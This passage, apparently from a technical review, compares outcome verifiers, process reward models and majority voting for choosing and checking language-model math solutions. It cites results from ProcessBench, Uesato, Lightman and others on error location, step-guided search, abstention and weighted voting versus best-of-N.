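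Singhi and colleagues also asked how to divide a growing budget between solutions and critiques. The best number of solutions grew faster than the best number of critiques, with an exponent 1.5 to 2 times as large in the fitted curves. Extra critiques can't help if none of the solutions is right.

### Choosing an answer and locating an error

An outcome verifier is often as good as a PRM for choosing an answer, and its labels are much easier to obtain, but a PRM is clearly better at locating errors. Zhang and colleagues tested their 72-billion-parameter outcome verifier on ProcessBench by scoring each prefix as if it were a complete solution. Averaged over the benchmark's four parts, it found the first error in 32% of flawed solutions and accepted 53% of sound ones, compared with 71% and 87% for the PRM of the same size.

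This contrasts with the 85% agreement that Uesato and colleagues found between their outcome verifier and human step labels. Locating an error is a stricter test because a scorer fails if it misjudges even one earlier step. A scorer with an independent 85% chance of judging each step correctly would get five steps in a row right only 44% of the time. The ProcessBench problems are also mostly harder than those in GSM8K. GPT-4.1-mini showed a similar contrast between whole responses and single steps on Mavi and colleagues' calculator problems.

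A vote over final answers can show that a trace ends at an unpopular answer, but not which step led there. A person correcting a solution, or a student trying to learn what went wrong, needs a step score or a written critique.

Step scores can also guide a trace before it is finished, which a vote cannot do. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, a search that used the PRM to decide which partial traces to continue beat the majority vote by 6.9 percentage points for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Choosing among finished traces accounted for 4.1 of those points and the search for the other 2.8. For larger solvers, the search reduced accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used their large PRM to pick the best of eight candidates at every step and reached 66.6%, while the outcome verifier reached 66.5% by picking one of eight finished traces. Uesato and colleagues found that choosing step by step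 raised final-answer error by one or two points.

PRMs and outcome verifiers can both work well for deciding when to withhold an answer. When Uesato and colleagues left out the 30% of questions with the lowest PRM scores, final-answer error on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. The outcome verifier gave a similar fivefold reduction. The reduction was only threefold when the solver was trained on final answers alone, possibly because its wrong steps made the scores less informative.

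### Combining votes and scores

An outcome verifier or PRM scores a trace from the content of its reasoning, without access to the other traces for the same question. Voting compares the final answers across those traces but doesn't use their reasoning. Combining votes with trace scores should help most when the two fail on different questions.

Uesato and colleagues tested seven differently trained solvers and found that weighting the vote by a verifier or PRM removed between 27% and 37% of the majority vote's errors. Final-answer error fell from 41.4% to 27.8% for the weakest solver and from 17.8% to 12.7% for one of the strongest. Most of this gain comes from the scores, because the weighted vote's error was only about one percentage point lower than that from picking the highest-scoring trace, or slightly more for solvers trained by reinforcement learning.

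The weights have to be informative, and average token confidence was not informative enough in the DeepConf experiments. Lightman and colleagues also tried weighting votes by a strong PRM's scores and saw no noticeable improvement over using the PRM alone.

One reason may be that a weighted vote can miss correct answers that the solver rarely reaches. On one trigonometry problem, Lightman and colleagues' solver succeeded 0.1% of the time, or about twice in 1,860 traces, and the PRM gave its highest score to a correct solution. In a weighted vote, two correct traces have a total weight of at most 2. If 1,000 wrong traces shared one answer and scored 0.01 each, their total would be 10, and the wrong answer would win. On an easy problem, a single wrong trace may get the highest score in a large pool and mislead best-of-N, but the combined weight of many correct traces protects a weighted vote.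 A weighted vote therefore suits questions that the solver often gets right, while best-of-N with an accurate scorer suits questions that it rarely solves.
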